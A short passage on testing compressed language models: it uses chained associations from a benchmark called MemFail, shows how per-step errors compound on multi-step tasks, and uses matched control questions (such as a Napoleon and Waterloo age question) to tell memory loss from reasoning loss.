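A tester could borrow the chains from *MemFail*. One of them goes from drinking espresso to calling one's mother, planning a day trip, packing snacks and taking photographs. The question is where the espresso leads. World knowledge doesn't help answer it, so if every link is in the prompt, lost facts cannot explain an error. *MemFail* stores the links separately to test retrieval, so the tester would have to put them together in the prompt.

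A tester who uses only short tasks could easily overlook the damage from compression, because errors compound over longer chains of steps. If compression lowers a model's reliability from 98% to 90% per step, accuracy on one-step tasks falls by only 8 points. On four-step tasks, it falls from about 92% to 66%, assuming independent errors.

Control questions should be worded like the questions in the main test. For the Waterloo question, a good control replaces Napoleon and the battle with an invented person and event but keeps the two dates. If the damaged model still answers 45, it can do the arithmetic, and its error on the original question probably came from memory. If it answers 46, supplying Napoleon's birth date would not have been enough, and the model needs a calculator as well as a search tool.
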